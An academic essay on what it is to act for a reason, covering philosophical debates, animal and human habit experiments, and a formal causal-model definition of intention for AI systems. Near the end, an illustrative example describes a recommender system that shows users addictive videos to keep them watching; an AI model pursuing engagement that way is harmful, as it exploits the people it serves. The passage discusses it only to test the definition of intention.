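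Butterfill accepts that the Mentalist and the Teleologist could agree about every reason for every action. They would still disagree about the order of explanation, because the Mentalist derives Ashwin's reason from his belief, while a Teleologist like Millikan derives the belief from the conditions for success.

He proposes that each side is right about one kind of action. A rat can press a lever in order to get sugar without thinking about reasons as reasons, so the Mentalist's account doesn't cover every purposive action. The Teleologist can't explain why Tom's reckless overtaking is irrational. On her view, reasons are conditions for an action's success, so they always favour the action. Ayesha's being unimpressed therefore can't be a reason, yet by his own standards Tom should have acted on it.

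The line between mechanistic and represented reasons is lower than the one Butterfill draws. A's walk resembles what he calls response behaviour, while C's walk is purposive but unreflective. Both sides of his dispute accept that beliefs help cause purposive action, so C can have a represented reason whichever side is right about what determines it. Even Millikan's theory of content is compatible with the difference between C and D, since two agents can have beliefs about the same thing while only one acts on its belief.

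### How much the agent has to represent

An agent could represent the light's relevance to its goal in at least three ways, each more demanding than the last. It could represent that light goes with food, that walking to the light leads to getting the food, or that these facts count in favour of walking.

An agent that represents only that light goes with food can still act on that representation. Suppose an agent uses the lamp to work out where the food is, and has a fixed routine of going wherever it takes food to be, as long as it wants some. Like C, it stays home when food becomes worthless and changes direction when it sees the keeper move the food. Now suppose the door of the lit alcove opens only one time in ten, and both agents have learned this. Walking there is now worth 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.11 to C. Walking to the dark alcove, whose door works, is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so C stays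 home. The agent with the routine still walks to the lit alcove.

This agent's belief about light and food guides where it goes, so its reason is represented with respect to the light, though mechanistic with respect to the walking. We therefore need only the weakest of the three demands to draw the distinction, provided that the representation affects the action in a way that fits. An agent that also represents the means is more adaptable, and we can say more about why it acted.

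Many philosophers insist on the strongest demand. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, says everyone should agree that the reason for which someone acts is something she took to favour her action. On Singh's definition, someone acts on a consideration when she represents it as a reason to act and that representation explains the action in the right way. To represent it this way, she only has to connect the consideration with the action under some concept of support. She needn't have a word for that concept, form a full belief, or judge that the action is best overall. Singh thinks every agent plausibly has such a concept, whereas Butterfill sees no sign that rats or dogs can reflect on reasons.

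Part of this disagreement is about how little counts as taking the lamp to favour walking. C meets Singh's demand if valuing the walk at 0.7 because of the lamp is enough, but not if C has to be able to ask whether the lamp is a *good* reason. Either way, C differs from A. The stronger ability makes a new kind of success and failure possible. Butterfill notes that we can't criticise someone for acting against a fact whose relevance he doesn't see, although we might criticise him for not seeing it. Tom does see the relevance, so his overtaking is irrational and not just mistaken.

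### Combining a goal with new knowledge

An agent that meets only the weaker demands can still turn new knowledge into new behaviour. Abel and Ho give the example of a person who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching is important for this. She starts to stretch without first being rewarded for it. Similarly, if C learned that the keeper hangs a red flag on any alcove with a jammed door, it would avoid flagged alcoves from the first day, whereas A would avoid them only after going unrewarded at several.

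Abel and Ho suggest that this ability to combine with knowledge of the world is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, and that devaluation experiments make use of it. Their example, moving the water in a maze to a new place, is closer to the moved-food test than to devaluation, because the rat still wants water just as much and only the water's location has changed.

An agent doesn't have to use everything it knows when it makes a choice. A driver may know every bike path in town and ignore them all when planning a route, because cars can't use them. Her knowledge of the paths is an idle representation for that drive, and ignoring it doesn't make her route worse. Idleness is a problem for D because D leaves out facts that would change the best choice.

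Abel and Ho also show what can happen when an intermediate target replaces a goal. Someone who hopes to run a marathon in under four hours might try each day to beat the previous day's time. Suppose that a five-minute improvement earns a reward of 5 and that slipping back carries no penalty. Alternating slow and fast days then earns 5 every two days indefinitely, without making the runner any quicker. A penalty of 5 for slipping back five minutes removes this gain. This illustrates a general result that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if each is a difference between the values assigned to successive situations. A runner who pursues daily improvement for its own sake, as B pursues light, needs that correction, whereas one who represents improvement as a means to the marathon goal can see that deliberately slow days don't help to achieve it.

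### The regress

C walks because it represents light as a sign of food. But if acting on a cue for a represented reason requires the agent to represent the cue's relevance, then acting on that representation seems to require representing its relevance too, and so on without end.

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) is the classic source of this problem. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. He then asks why he must accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to grant a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise then asks for another premise, linking all three to the conclusion. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the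 Tortoise expects several million more.

Boghossian (2014) raises the question for inference, by which he means reasoning with beliefs. According to his *taking condition*, a person who infers something takes her premises to support her conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of this. Wright (2012) discusses Boghossian's example of someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. The condition is attractive because one belief can cause another without the person inferring anything, much as the climber's belief caused his hand to loosen. But if taking the premises to support the conclusion is just another belief, it seems to be another premise, like those Achilles writes in his notebook.

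Even ordinary examples give reason to doubt the condition. In later work, Boghossian grants that in the rain case the conclusion seems to come immediately and automatically, without a separate state of taking the premises to support it. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* goes further and denies that inference requires the person to represent this support at all. On this view, you treat your premises as supporting your conclusion only in the trivial sense that you infer it from them.

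The same difficulty arises for actions. McAninch (2015) describes a view on which acting for a reason requires reflectively recognising that reason, since otherwise the action wouldn't properly be the agent's own. Peter Railton (2004) and Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (2012) argued that this threatens a regress, because reflectively recognising a reason seems to be an action too, and so would require recognising a reason for doing it. Christine Korsgaard, who accepts the requirement, tries to stop the regress by appealing to principles that anyone must follow to count as acting. McAninch denies that this works, and he seems to be right, because an agent still has to get from accepting a principle to following it.

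Railton replies that we must be able to respond to reasons without first judging that we should. Arpaly and Schroeder argue for this too. Deliberating is voluntary, and we do voluntary things for reasons. If we always had to deliberate before doing something for a reason, every deliberation would need an earlier one. So some processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary must allow us to think and act for reasons. Arpaly and Schroeder think these processes are fundamental and present everywhere, and that deliberation is a valuable tool we use by means of them.

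Boghossian would disagree with part of this. He denies that *sub-personal* processes, which happen inside a person without being anything the person does, can solve the problem for reasoning that a person does. He may be right about people, but the difference between A and C requires only that C's representation of light and food guide its walk, whether or not C carries out each step itself.

### Where representation runs out

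D is in much the same position as the Tortoise. It has all the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't affect what it does. If we also gave D the knowledge that the link between light and food counts in favour of walking to the light, this representation wouldn't affect what it does either.

Adding to the climber's thoughts doesn't help either. If he also thinks he has some reason to let go, that thought may only unnerve him more. Davidson considered adding a desire to loosen his hold, but saw that this would still leave unexplained how the climber's belief and original desire produced the new desire, and how the new desire loosened his hand.

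This counts against a step in Butterfill's argument. Richard acts on the belief that his subordinate is wealthy, but he doesn't consider her wealth a reason to favour her. Butterfill infers that the Mentalist must explain "the right way" by the agent's awareness of reasons as reasons. But that awareness can also have no effect on what someone does, as in Jordy's case, or cause an action by unnerving them. It too would have to cause the action in the right way. So representing something as a reason isn't enough to make it the agent's reason, and C's walk suggests that it isn't necessary for guiding action either.

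C ultimately acts because of a mechanism that it doesn't represent. C multiplies the odds by the value of the food, subtracts the effort, compares the totals and walks. Nothing in C represents that it should multiply, or that it should take the action with the highest total. We could store that last rule in C's memory, so that C could replace it with a more cautious one after a run of bad days. C would then be acting on the rule as well, but some further process that C doesn't represent would have to read the rule and carry it out.

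A and C therefore both depend on bare mechanism. In A the percept causes the walk directly, while in C it does so through a state that represents the relation between light and food, which C can revise when it learns something new. So the question "Does this agent act on represented reasons?" is usually too coarse. We have to ask which relations the agent represents and which of those representations guide the action, since an agent can represent what the light means and still have only a fixed routine for reaching the food.

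Bare mechanism also settles which option an agent takes when its reasons don't favor one. If both lamps are off and the food is equally likely to be in either alcove, each walk is worth 0.3 to C. If C goes left, its odds and its desire for food explain why it went, but something else explains why it went left, perhaps the order in which it checks the alcoves. Joseph Raz thought that people are normally in a similar position, with several options and no strongest reason for any of them, and he concluded that their reasons can't completely explain what they do. Bridges replies that we can give someone's reason for doing something without saying why she did that instead of something else. A woman who drives downtown to get a haircut has a reason for going, whether or not she can say why she didn't take the train.

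## Animal experiments that separate the two causes

An animal might know what a cue means and still respond to it only by a fixed routine. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a standard that excludes such cases, and they restated it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Under this standard, we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action comes from a rational interaction between the two. The belief has to be *instrumental*, meaning it is about what the action causes, and the desire has to be for that outcome.

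Heyes and Dickinson's standard is stricter than the definition of a represented reason. An animal that uses a light to find food, but approaches the food by a fixed routine, would fail it because the animal has no belief about what approaching does.

Experimenters test each half of the standard separately. They use devaluation to test for the desire. To test for the belief, they break the connection between the action and the outcome and check whether the animal acts less.

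### Making the food worthless

Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe an early devaluation experiment by Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then made them dislike the food by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered food. Rats with moderate training pressed less, but rats trained long after they had mastered the task kept pressing, even though they no longer wanted the food.

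If presses had still delivered the food in the last stage, the nasty taste after each press could have weakened even a bare link between the lever and pressing. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, report that heavily trained animals quickly cut back on an action that delivers the devalued food. Because the last stage involved no food, a rat could adjust only by combining two things it had learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

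A rat that felt ill might press less for anything, so experimenters often train two actions. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals in goal-directed behavior* describes a version in which an animal presses a lever for one food and pulls a chain for another, then eats one of the foods until it is full. If it then neglects only the action that earned that food, it must have stored which action earns which food, and isn't just sluggish. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, describe a classic experiment of this kind in which rats worked less for the poisoned food even after extensive training.

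Long training doesn't always produce a habit, and habits can form without it. Smith and Graybiel note that this can happen in rats when food becomes available after varying lengths of time, rather than after a certain number of presses. On this schedule, pressing faster brings little extra food, so the rat has less chance to learn that its presses matter.

The overtrained rats may still have known what the lever was for. Smith and Graybiel list experiments in which damaging or temporarily silencing the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the rat's brain, made normally habitual behaviour sensitive to the value of the food. Damage before training could have prevented the habit from forming. But if silencing the region *after* training is enough, the rat must have kept its knowledge of the food all along without that knowledge affecting its behaviour, as in agent D.

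### Making the action pointless

In *contingency degradation*, experimenters leave the food as attractive as ever but start giving it away, so that the animal gets it whether or not it acts. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of how much an action matters:

ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome given no action)

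Suppose a rat has a 0.05 chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. ΔP, the difference between these two probabilities, is then 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers pellets with probability 0.05 in seconds when the rat doesn't press, ΔP falls to zero. Food still follows presses as often as before, so by Thorndike's law the link between lever and pressing should stay strong. But if the rat was pressing because it believed that presses produce food, it loses its reason to press once it learns that food is just as likely without pressing.

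*Inhibiting Rho kinase promotes goal-directed decision making and blocks habitual responding for cocaine* uses a typical procedure. Animals first learn to poke their noses into two holes for food. In one 25-minute session, they have access to only one hole, which delivers a pellet after every two pokes on average. In another, they have access to only the other hole, and pellets arrive at the same rate as before whether or not they poke. The next day, both holes are open for 5 to 15 minutes and neither gives food. An animal that has noticed the difference prefers the hole where its pokes produced food, while one acting out of habit uses both.

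Free food might also make an animal act less by filling it up or distracting it. The marmoset experiment in *Controlling one's world* controls for this with two actions that earn different juices. The experimenters give one juice away and check whether the monkeys cut back more on the action that earns the same juice. Fullness and distraction affect both actions equally, so they can't explain a larger drop in the one that the free juice has made pointless.

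People can learn that an action has become pointless without changing what they do. As its title reports, the study of obsessive-compulsive disorder found that patients' behaviour did not match their knowledge of what their actions did. This is the same condition as D's, except that it involves belief rather than desire.

### Food that retreats

Omission experiments go further than contingency degradation because the action prevents the outcome. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. Whenever a chick moved, the cup moved in the same direction, twice as far for 20 of the chicks and half as far for the other 20.

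Suppose a chick starts one metre from the cup, and the cup moves in the same direction as the chick. If the cup moves half as far as the chick, the chick catches it after walking two metres toward it. If the cup moves twice as far, walking half a metre toward it leaves the chick a metre and a half away. To eat, the chick has to walk one metre away from the cup, which catches up from behind.

The chicks with the slower cup did well, so a moving cup didn't deter them. Most of the others kept running toward the food and so kept losing it. Watson, de Wit and colleagues (2012), who recount the experiment in *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances*, conclude that the chicks' approach was mainly *Pavlovian*. A Pavlovian response depends on a cue occurring together with something the animal needs, whatever the response achieves, whereas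 an *instrumental* response, like pressing a lever for food, depends on its results.

Pigeons show the same thing with lights. In an experiment by Brown and Jenkins, a small disc lit up shortly before grain arrived, and the birds didn't have to do anything to get the grain. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the disc during 160 trials, and most of them first did so between trials 20 and 40.

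Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a light predicted food and pecked the light at a high rate. The rule then changed so that any trial with pecking ended without food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the light stopped predicting food and the pecking died away. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the light again, and the pecking soon returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

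A reward-trained habit should not behave this way. Under the model-free updating that produced agent A's link, pecking would lose its value because it never paid, and food on the other trials would strengthen whatever the bird was doing then. The pigeon's pecking instead follows the relation between *light* and food, which it tracks quite well, and ignores the relation between *pecking* and food. Three kinds of response therefore give three patterns of results:

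| Response | Food loses its value | Responding cancels the food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed action | Falls, once the animal knows the new value | Stops |
| Habit | Continues until the animal experiences the consequences | Continues at first, then weakens |
| Pavlovian approach | Often falls | Returns whenever the cue predicts food again |

The bottom row shows why it is risky to rely on devaluation alone. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that Pavlovian responses, unlike habits, are often sensitive to devaluation, although both are insensitive to what the response achieves. An experimenter who only devalued the food might easily mistake a Pavlovian response for a goal-directed action.

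### The dispute with Allen and Bekoff

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff defended the interpretation that the chicks did act on a belief and a desire, but settled for a poor rate of success. Approaching the bowl still got them food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching brings food. Perhaps the chicks also never discovered that backing away worked better.

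The pigeon's cycle counts against this reading because of when the pecking returns. A bird that pecked because it thought pecking sometimes brought food should become more confident when food follows a peck and less confident when food comes without one. For this pigeon, the chance of food was zero after a peck and close to one without a peck, so ΔP was about −1. Yet the trials on which it held back and ate restored its pecking. The pigeon had also discovered that holding back worked, since it experienced this in every cycle.

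Heyes and Dickinson use the record of only one pigeon to answer a point about chicks in a different apparatus. A defender could also say that a bird has good grounds to keep trying, because it has always got food by approaching it and pecking. A few dozen unusual trials might reasonably not change its belief that this works.

An older experiment makes this defence much harder. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching, so the birds had no chance to approach food or water and learn that approaching works. The chicks still approached a lit key paired with food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it, even on an omission schedule. They didn't do this when the key was paired with sand. We could still say the chicks were born believing that approaching works, but a belief that no experience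 produced and that contrary experience doesn't correct is hard to tell apart from a direct link between a food signal and approach.

Allen and Bekoff objected more generally that no experiment by itself can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs. If a rat keeps pressing after devaluation, we can always say that it still wanted the food, or that it believed something else. Heyes and Dickinson accept this, and say that they meant their criteria to be useful rather than logically decisive. They think explanations by belief and desire are so tempting that the practical difficulty is giving them up. If nothing could count against such an explanation, we would have to say that sunflowers turn toward the sun because of their beliefs and desires.

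Allen and Bekoff also thought that the criteria neglect animals' evolutionary history, and that a state with content, such as a predator's "search image" of its prey or a bee's "cognitive map", might show in behaviour without any practical reasoning. Heyes and Dickinson reply that evolution makes even unthinking behaviour look sensible in an animal's normal surroundings, so experimenters have to change those surroundings. They also ask how anyone could distinguish behaviour that a belief causes non-rationally from behaviour that no belief causes. Davidson's climber poses the same problem, because an observer who saw only his slackening grip would learn nothing about what he believed.

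I think Heyes and Dickinson are right about the criteria an action must meet before we can say the animal did it to get food. They go too far if they mean that only such actions can reveal what an animal represents. When a Pavlovian response drops because the food was made unappealing elsewhere, the cue must retrieve some information about that particular food, whether or not the animal reasons about how to get it.

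In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) objects to fixing a definition before doing the experiments. Early chemists studied gold by its colour, density and hardness, but would have gone wrong if they had defined it by those properties. This is a good reason to treat the 1990 criteria as provisional, but not to skip the tests. The finding that Pavlovian approach passes one test and fails the other could lead researchers to revise their categories.

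### Going to the lever or to the cup

Animals can also learn the same thing about a cue but respond to it differently. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience to Reward Cues* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment from about 75 years earlier, in which the psychologist Karl Zener rang a bell before feeding dogs that were free to move about. Some dogs took a step toward the bell and then backed up to eat. Others glanced at the bell and then stared at the food pan.

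Meyer and colleagues pooled results from 1,878 rats. A lever slid into the cage for eight seconds, and then food arrived in a cup, whatever the rat did. *Sign-trackers* went to the lever, *goal-trackers* went to the cup, and some rats switched between the two. Each rat's score averaged three comparisons between lever and cup: how many times it touched each, on how many trials it did so, and how quickly. Scores ran from −1 for a rat that responded only to the cup to +1 for one that responded only to the lever, and the researchers classified the rats using cutoffs of −0.5 and +0.5. By the fourth and fifth days the rats had separated into two groups. On average, sign-trackers and goal-trackers made only their preferred response on more than 80% of trials.

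Pearce, Fuchs and Keller (2022) write in *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks in understanding food* that all the animals learn equally well that the lever predicts food. The animals differ in *incentive salience*, the motivational pull a cue can acquire. Meyer and colleagues list three signs of it: animals approach the cue, work to get it, and seek the associated reward more when the cue is present. When animals have to learn something new to obtain the lever, it is a better reward for sign-trackers than for goal-trackers. The sign-tracker thus looks like agent B, which presses a switch just to get light.

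The term "goal-tracker" describes where the rat goes but not why, so a goal-tracker may not be agent C. The food comes whether or not the rat has its head in the cup, and Hershberger's chicks also ran to a food cup. To find out whether a goal-tracker goes to the cup *in order to* eat, we would have to withhold the food whenever it goes there.

Townsend, Amaya and colleagues (2023) did this with sign-trackers in *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible*, using a breed of rat in which nearly every animal sign-tracks. For 12 days, one lever appeared 25 times a day and was followed by a pellet each time, while a second lever was never followed by one. For the next seven days, moving the first lever cancelled the pellet. The rats soon pressed it less and earned more food. They were still interested in the lever, but they stopped biting and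 grabbing it and instead sniffed it or stared at it, which didn't cancel the pellet.

These rats were therefore more sensitive to consequences than the pigeon seems to have been. They mainly gave up pressing the lever, which lost them pellets, but remained strongly attracted to it. If the lever had merely stopped predicting food, their sniffing should have faded along with their pressing. When the researchers used a drug to block one type of receptor for the chemical messenger acetylcholine, deep in the front of the brain, rats at first persisted in pressing. Once rats had learned the new arrangement, the same drug made them sign-track less and turn more to where the food arrived.

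Devaluation could show whether the lever's attraction still depends on the food. If spoiling the food makes the lever less attractive, the rat isn't pursuing the lever entirely for its own sake. Townsend and colleagues cite several studies in which sign-tracking was sensitive to the reward's value, but they also report that the underlying attraction to a cue tends to persist when conditions change. So far, the lever seems to be a valued cue to a degree that varies with the rat and the procedure.

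Knowing that a cue predicts food does not make approaching it an act done to get food. What a rat has learned about the lever and the food does help cause its approach, since it largely ignores a lever that leads to nothing. But sign-trackers and goal-trackers have both learned that the lever predicts food, and sign-trackers go to the lever while goal-trackers go to the food tray. Neither has to approach anything for the food to be delivered.

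### When thinking of food is not wanting it

A cue can also affect actions that an animal learned separately from it. Eder and Dignath describe a study in which hungry rats learned that one signal predicted sugar and another predicted food pellets. In separate training, the rats learned to earn one food by pulling a chain and the other by pressing a lever. When a signal came on in a later test, the rats favoured the action that had earned the food it predicted, although they had never performed that action with that signal. Psychologists call this *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*.

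The experimenters then used poison to give the rats an aversion to one of the foods. The rats worked less for that food overall, as goal-directed animals should, but its signal still increased the matching action as much as before. A single lever press could thus have two causes, only one of which depended on how much the rat wanted the food. Watson and colleagues report a similar result in smokers. Health warnings or nicotine replacement reduced how hard the smokers worked for cigarettes, but pictures and other cues that predicted cigarettes still made them work harder.

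One explanation is that the cue reminds the animal of what the food is like but not of how good it is. The thought of the food then triggers the action that used to produce it. If so, a representation of food can cause an action even when the animal isn't pursuing food.

Balleine and Dezfouli describe an experiment that separates an outcome's role as a cue from its role as a goal. Rats learned two actions in strict alternation, the first earning one food and the second earning another. After both actions had stopped producing food and the rats had given up on them, the experimenters gave them the first food without requiring either action. The rats then performed the second action, which used to follow that food. If the food had reminded them of a goal, they should have returned to the first action, which used to earn it. Making the first food unattractive didn't weaken the effect, so it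 was acting as a cue and not as a goal. In a related experiment, rats performed the chosen action less vigorously when the food it earned was devalued, so that food was acting as a goal.

Human experiments suggest that some kinds of devaluation eliminate the boost from a cue. Eder and Dignath had people learn to earn red or yellow lemonade, then made one of them taste foul. When participants had to drink what they earned right after each block of trials, cues for the spoiled lemonade no longer made them work for it. When they could take the bottles home instead, the effect of the cues disappeared in the first block and returned in the second. Eder and Dignath argue that many earlier studies hadn't made the outcome bad enough.

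### Where the tests mislead

An experimenter can change an animal's needs without changing what it wants. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats and then made them thirsty. Sugar solution should then have been worth more to the rats than dry pellets, but they worked harder for it only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes a similar case, in which rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry don't press less when full until they have eaten that food while full.

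Heyes and Dickinson use the thirsty rats to show how a researcher could wrongly conclude that an action isn't goal-directed. The rats do combine a belief about the action with a value for the outcome, but that value is stored, and they revise it by tasting the outcome. In agent C's formula, thirst doesn't change U(*o*) until the rat drinks.

Pavlovian responses often change immediately with hunger or thirst. An experimenter who changed the rats' needs and tested them straight away could therefore mistake Pavlovian approach for goal-directed action and a reasoned lever press for a habit.

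Balleine and Dezfouli raise a broader problem with diagnosing habits this way. Researchers infer that an action is goal-directed when animals whose food has lost its value behave differently from animals whose food hasn't, and they usually infer a habit when they find no difference. But animals that were confused or forgetful, or that had trouble connecting what they knew with what they wanted, would also show no difference. A partial drop in pressing is inconclusive too. Eder and Dignath note that a rat that keeps pressing a little may be checking whether the lever still works, or may not have been put off the food completely.

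In rats, long training often makes actions insensitive to devaluation, but by 2018 only one published experiment, with 31 participants, had shown the same in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce the effect in people and failed each time.

In one of the experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist. One group had two training trials with each signal, and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that it would get no more shocks. Anyone who kept pressing the pedal for that wrist would seem to be acting out of habit. Longer training didn't make people do this more, either here or in the other experiments, two of which closely followed the original study. But 33 trials is not much compared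 with years of locking a front door, so these results cast more doubt on the laboratory tasks than on human habits.

Two other teams that failed to reproduce the original result suggested that their task created habits too easily. Even after one day of training, most of their participants hardly changed their behaviour when they had eaten one of the snacks until they were full. If those participants already had strong habits, two more days of training could add little.

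In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many participants still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat what they earned and could save it for later. If so, their key presses were goal-directed, and the experimenters were wrong about the goal.

To test this, the researchers replaced snacks with money. Participants pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which added to their pay. Some trained for one day and some for three. Then they read that gold would now reduce their pay, and they went on pressing without seeing any rewards. Of the 107 participants in the analysis, 71 (66%) fell into a group that clearly cut back on pressing for gold. Most of the other 36 cut back too, but less. Extra training didn't make people less sensitive to the change. If anything, it made them more sensitive,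 since 40 of the 52 people with three days of training were in the sensitive group, against 31 of the 55 with one day.

The people who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued picture as less unpleasant, as if they had missed or misunderstood the message. The correlation between ratings and behaviour was 0.32. The researchers also reanalysed the two earlier snack studies and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between how much the snack had lost its appeal and how much people changed their behaviour. Changes in hunger didn't predict behaviour.

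These correlations are modest and come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned. Weak devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits but not all. Losing money may also make people stop and think in a way that a full stomach does not, so the new experiment can't show that nobody in the snack studies had a habit. It does show that researchers need to check whether *each* participant has stopped wanting the outcome, because average ratings can drop even when many people still want it.

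Time pressure may be a better way to expose human habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded out of habit when they had to answer very quickly, but the same people acted on their goals when they had longer to prepare. Their knowledge of the outcome affected their responses only when they had enough time.

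## Causal models that define the outcome an agent acts for

An animal that works for food loses its reason to work when experimenters give it the food anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build a definition of intention on a similar idea and apply it to AI systems. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of intention for such systems. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes this as an open problem and quotes the textbook writers Shoham and Leyton-Brown, who called the attempt to formally define intention "the road to hell".

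### Chance, decisions and utility

Ward and colleagues use *structural causal influence models*. Each is a causal diagram with a rule for working out each variable from its causes. The environment determines the *chance variables*, such as where the food is. The agent chooses the *decision variables*, and arrows into a decision variable show what the agent can observe before choosing. The agent tries to maximize the expected total of the *utility variables*. The chance variables also depend on random inputs, and one full assignment of these inputs is called a *setting*.

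The model has no rule for the decision because the agent supplies it. This rule, the agent's *policy*, gives a choice for everything the agent might observe. In the room with two alcoves, the agent sees the lamp and chooses where to walk. Its choice and the food's location determine whether it eats.

An intervention replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, "the agent eats, whatever it does" replaces the rule that determines whether the agent eats.

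### Guaranteeing the outcome

In Ward and colleagues' first version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth -3, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 7 and leaving it alone 0. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so Bob would no longer burn it. He therefore intends to get the money. If something else were certain to wreck Alice's car, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and Bob would still burn it, so he doesn't intend to wreck the car.

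This version fails when someone has several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 2 to her and the gift costs 3, so giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If any one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, not giving would be worth only 2. She would still give, so the test would imply that she intended none of them. If any two were guaranteed, not giving would be worth 4, and she would not give. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a *set* of outcomes that passes the test together.

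But two benefits plus the mailing list would also pass, as would Bob's payout plus the wrecked car. The definition excludes side effects such as the mailing list and the car by requiring the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it passes.

The full definition compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative π̂ that it could have followed:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with **Y** fixed as under π in the settings **W**]

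Here E[U] is expected total utility, as the agent sees it. **Y** is the set of variables to fix, which must include the outcome in question. **W** gives the settings in which to fix each variable, and must include the setting in question. Both **Y** and **W** must be minimal.

Minimal settings matter when an outcome sometimes happens by luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender system that shows people addictive videos to keep them watching. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. The recommender doesn't intend this outcome, because it would have happened under any policy, and fixing it therefore makes no alternative more attractive. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gives the opposite result. It requires the intended outcome to be the best one possible under the policy, so if the recommender scores highest when a user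 falls asleep, it intends the user to watch only in that case.

### Delivering food in the alcoves

To apply the inequality to C, we take staying put as the alternative policy and fix eating as it would have been if C had walked to the light. To do this, we suppose the keeper brings C a meal where it stands on exactly the days when the lit alcove would have held one. Staying put is then worth 0.9, more than the 0.7 for walking, so C intends to eat.

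The keeper must also make sure that walking can't earn C a second meal. If it could, and C wanted one, walking would be worth an extra 0.7 even after the delivery. C would keep walking, and an observer might conclude that food had never been its goal.

Delivering food makes no difference to B. But reaching the lit alcove without effort would be worth 1 to B instead of 0.8, so B intends to reach the light. C also intends to reach it, because getting there without effort would be worth 0.9 to C. The definition counts means as intended along with ends. Ward and colleagues' coffee-fetching robot likewise intends to get the beans and to work the espresso machine.

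If D values food as C does, the same sum gives 0.9 against 0.7, so the definition implies that D intends to eat, even though its knowledge about food plays no part in what it does. The inequality tests whether a policy makes sense given the agent's beliefs and values, but not whether those beliefs and values produced it. Davidson's climber would also meet the inequality if we modelled his slackening grip as a decision.

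### Looking for a change of policy

Applying the inequality requires knowing what the agent believes and values, which is difficult with AI systems. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version that uses a model of the actual environment and doesn't require an observer to know the agent's utility. They represent the agent as a *policy oracle*, which gives the policy it would adopt under each possible intervention. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome, as part of a minimal set, makes the agent change its policy.

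On this version, C intends to eat, while A, B and D do not. The observer has to check whether an agent's *policy* has changed, not just its movement. If the keeper puts the lamp right beside A, A no longer crosses the room, but it still follows its old rule of facing the light and stepping forward.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions. First, the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention. Second, it adopts π instead of the alternative π̂ only if π is strictly better.

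The proof uses the fact that fixing an outcome at the value it would have under π changes nothing for an agent that still follows π. If an optimal agent switches to π̂, then π̂ with the outcome fixed must be at least as good as π originally was, so the inequality holds. Conversely, if the inequality is strict, an optimal agent must switch, and if the two sides are equal, it switches by the second assumption.

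The versions disagree about D because D, which ignores what it knows about the food, isn't robustly optimal.

Neither version addresses whether the agent represents the light as a sign of food. Ward and colleagues prove that intending an outcome requires the same kind of causal path as an instrumental control incentive, so the lamp can't be an outcome that C intends.

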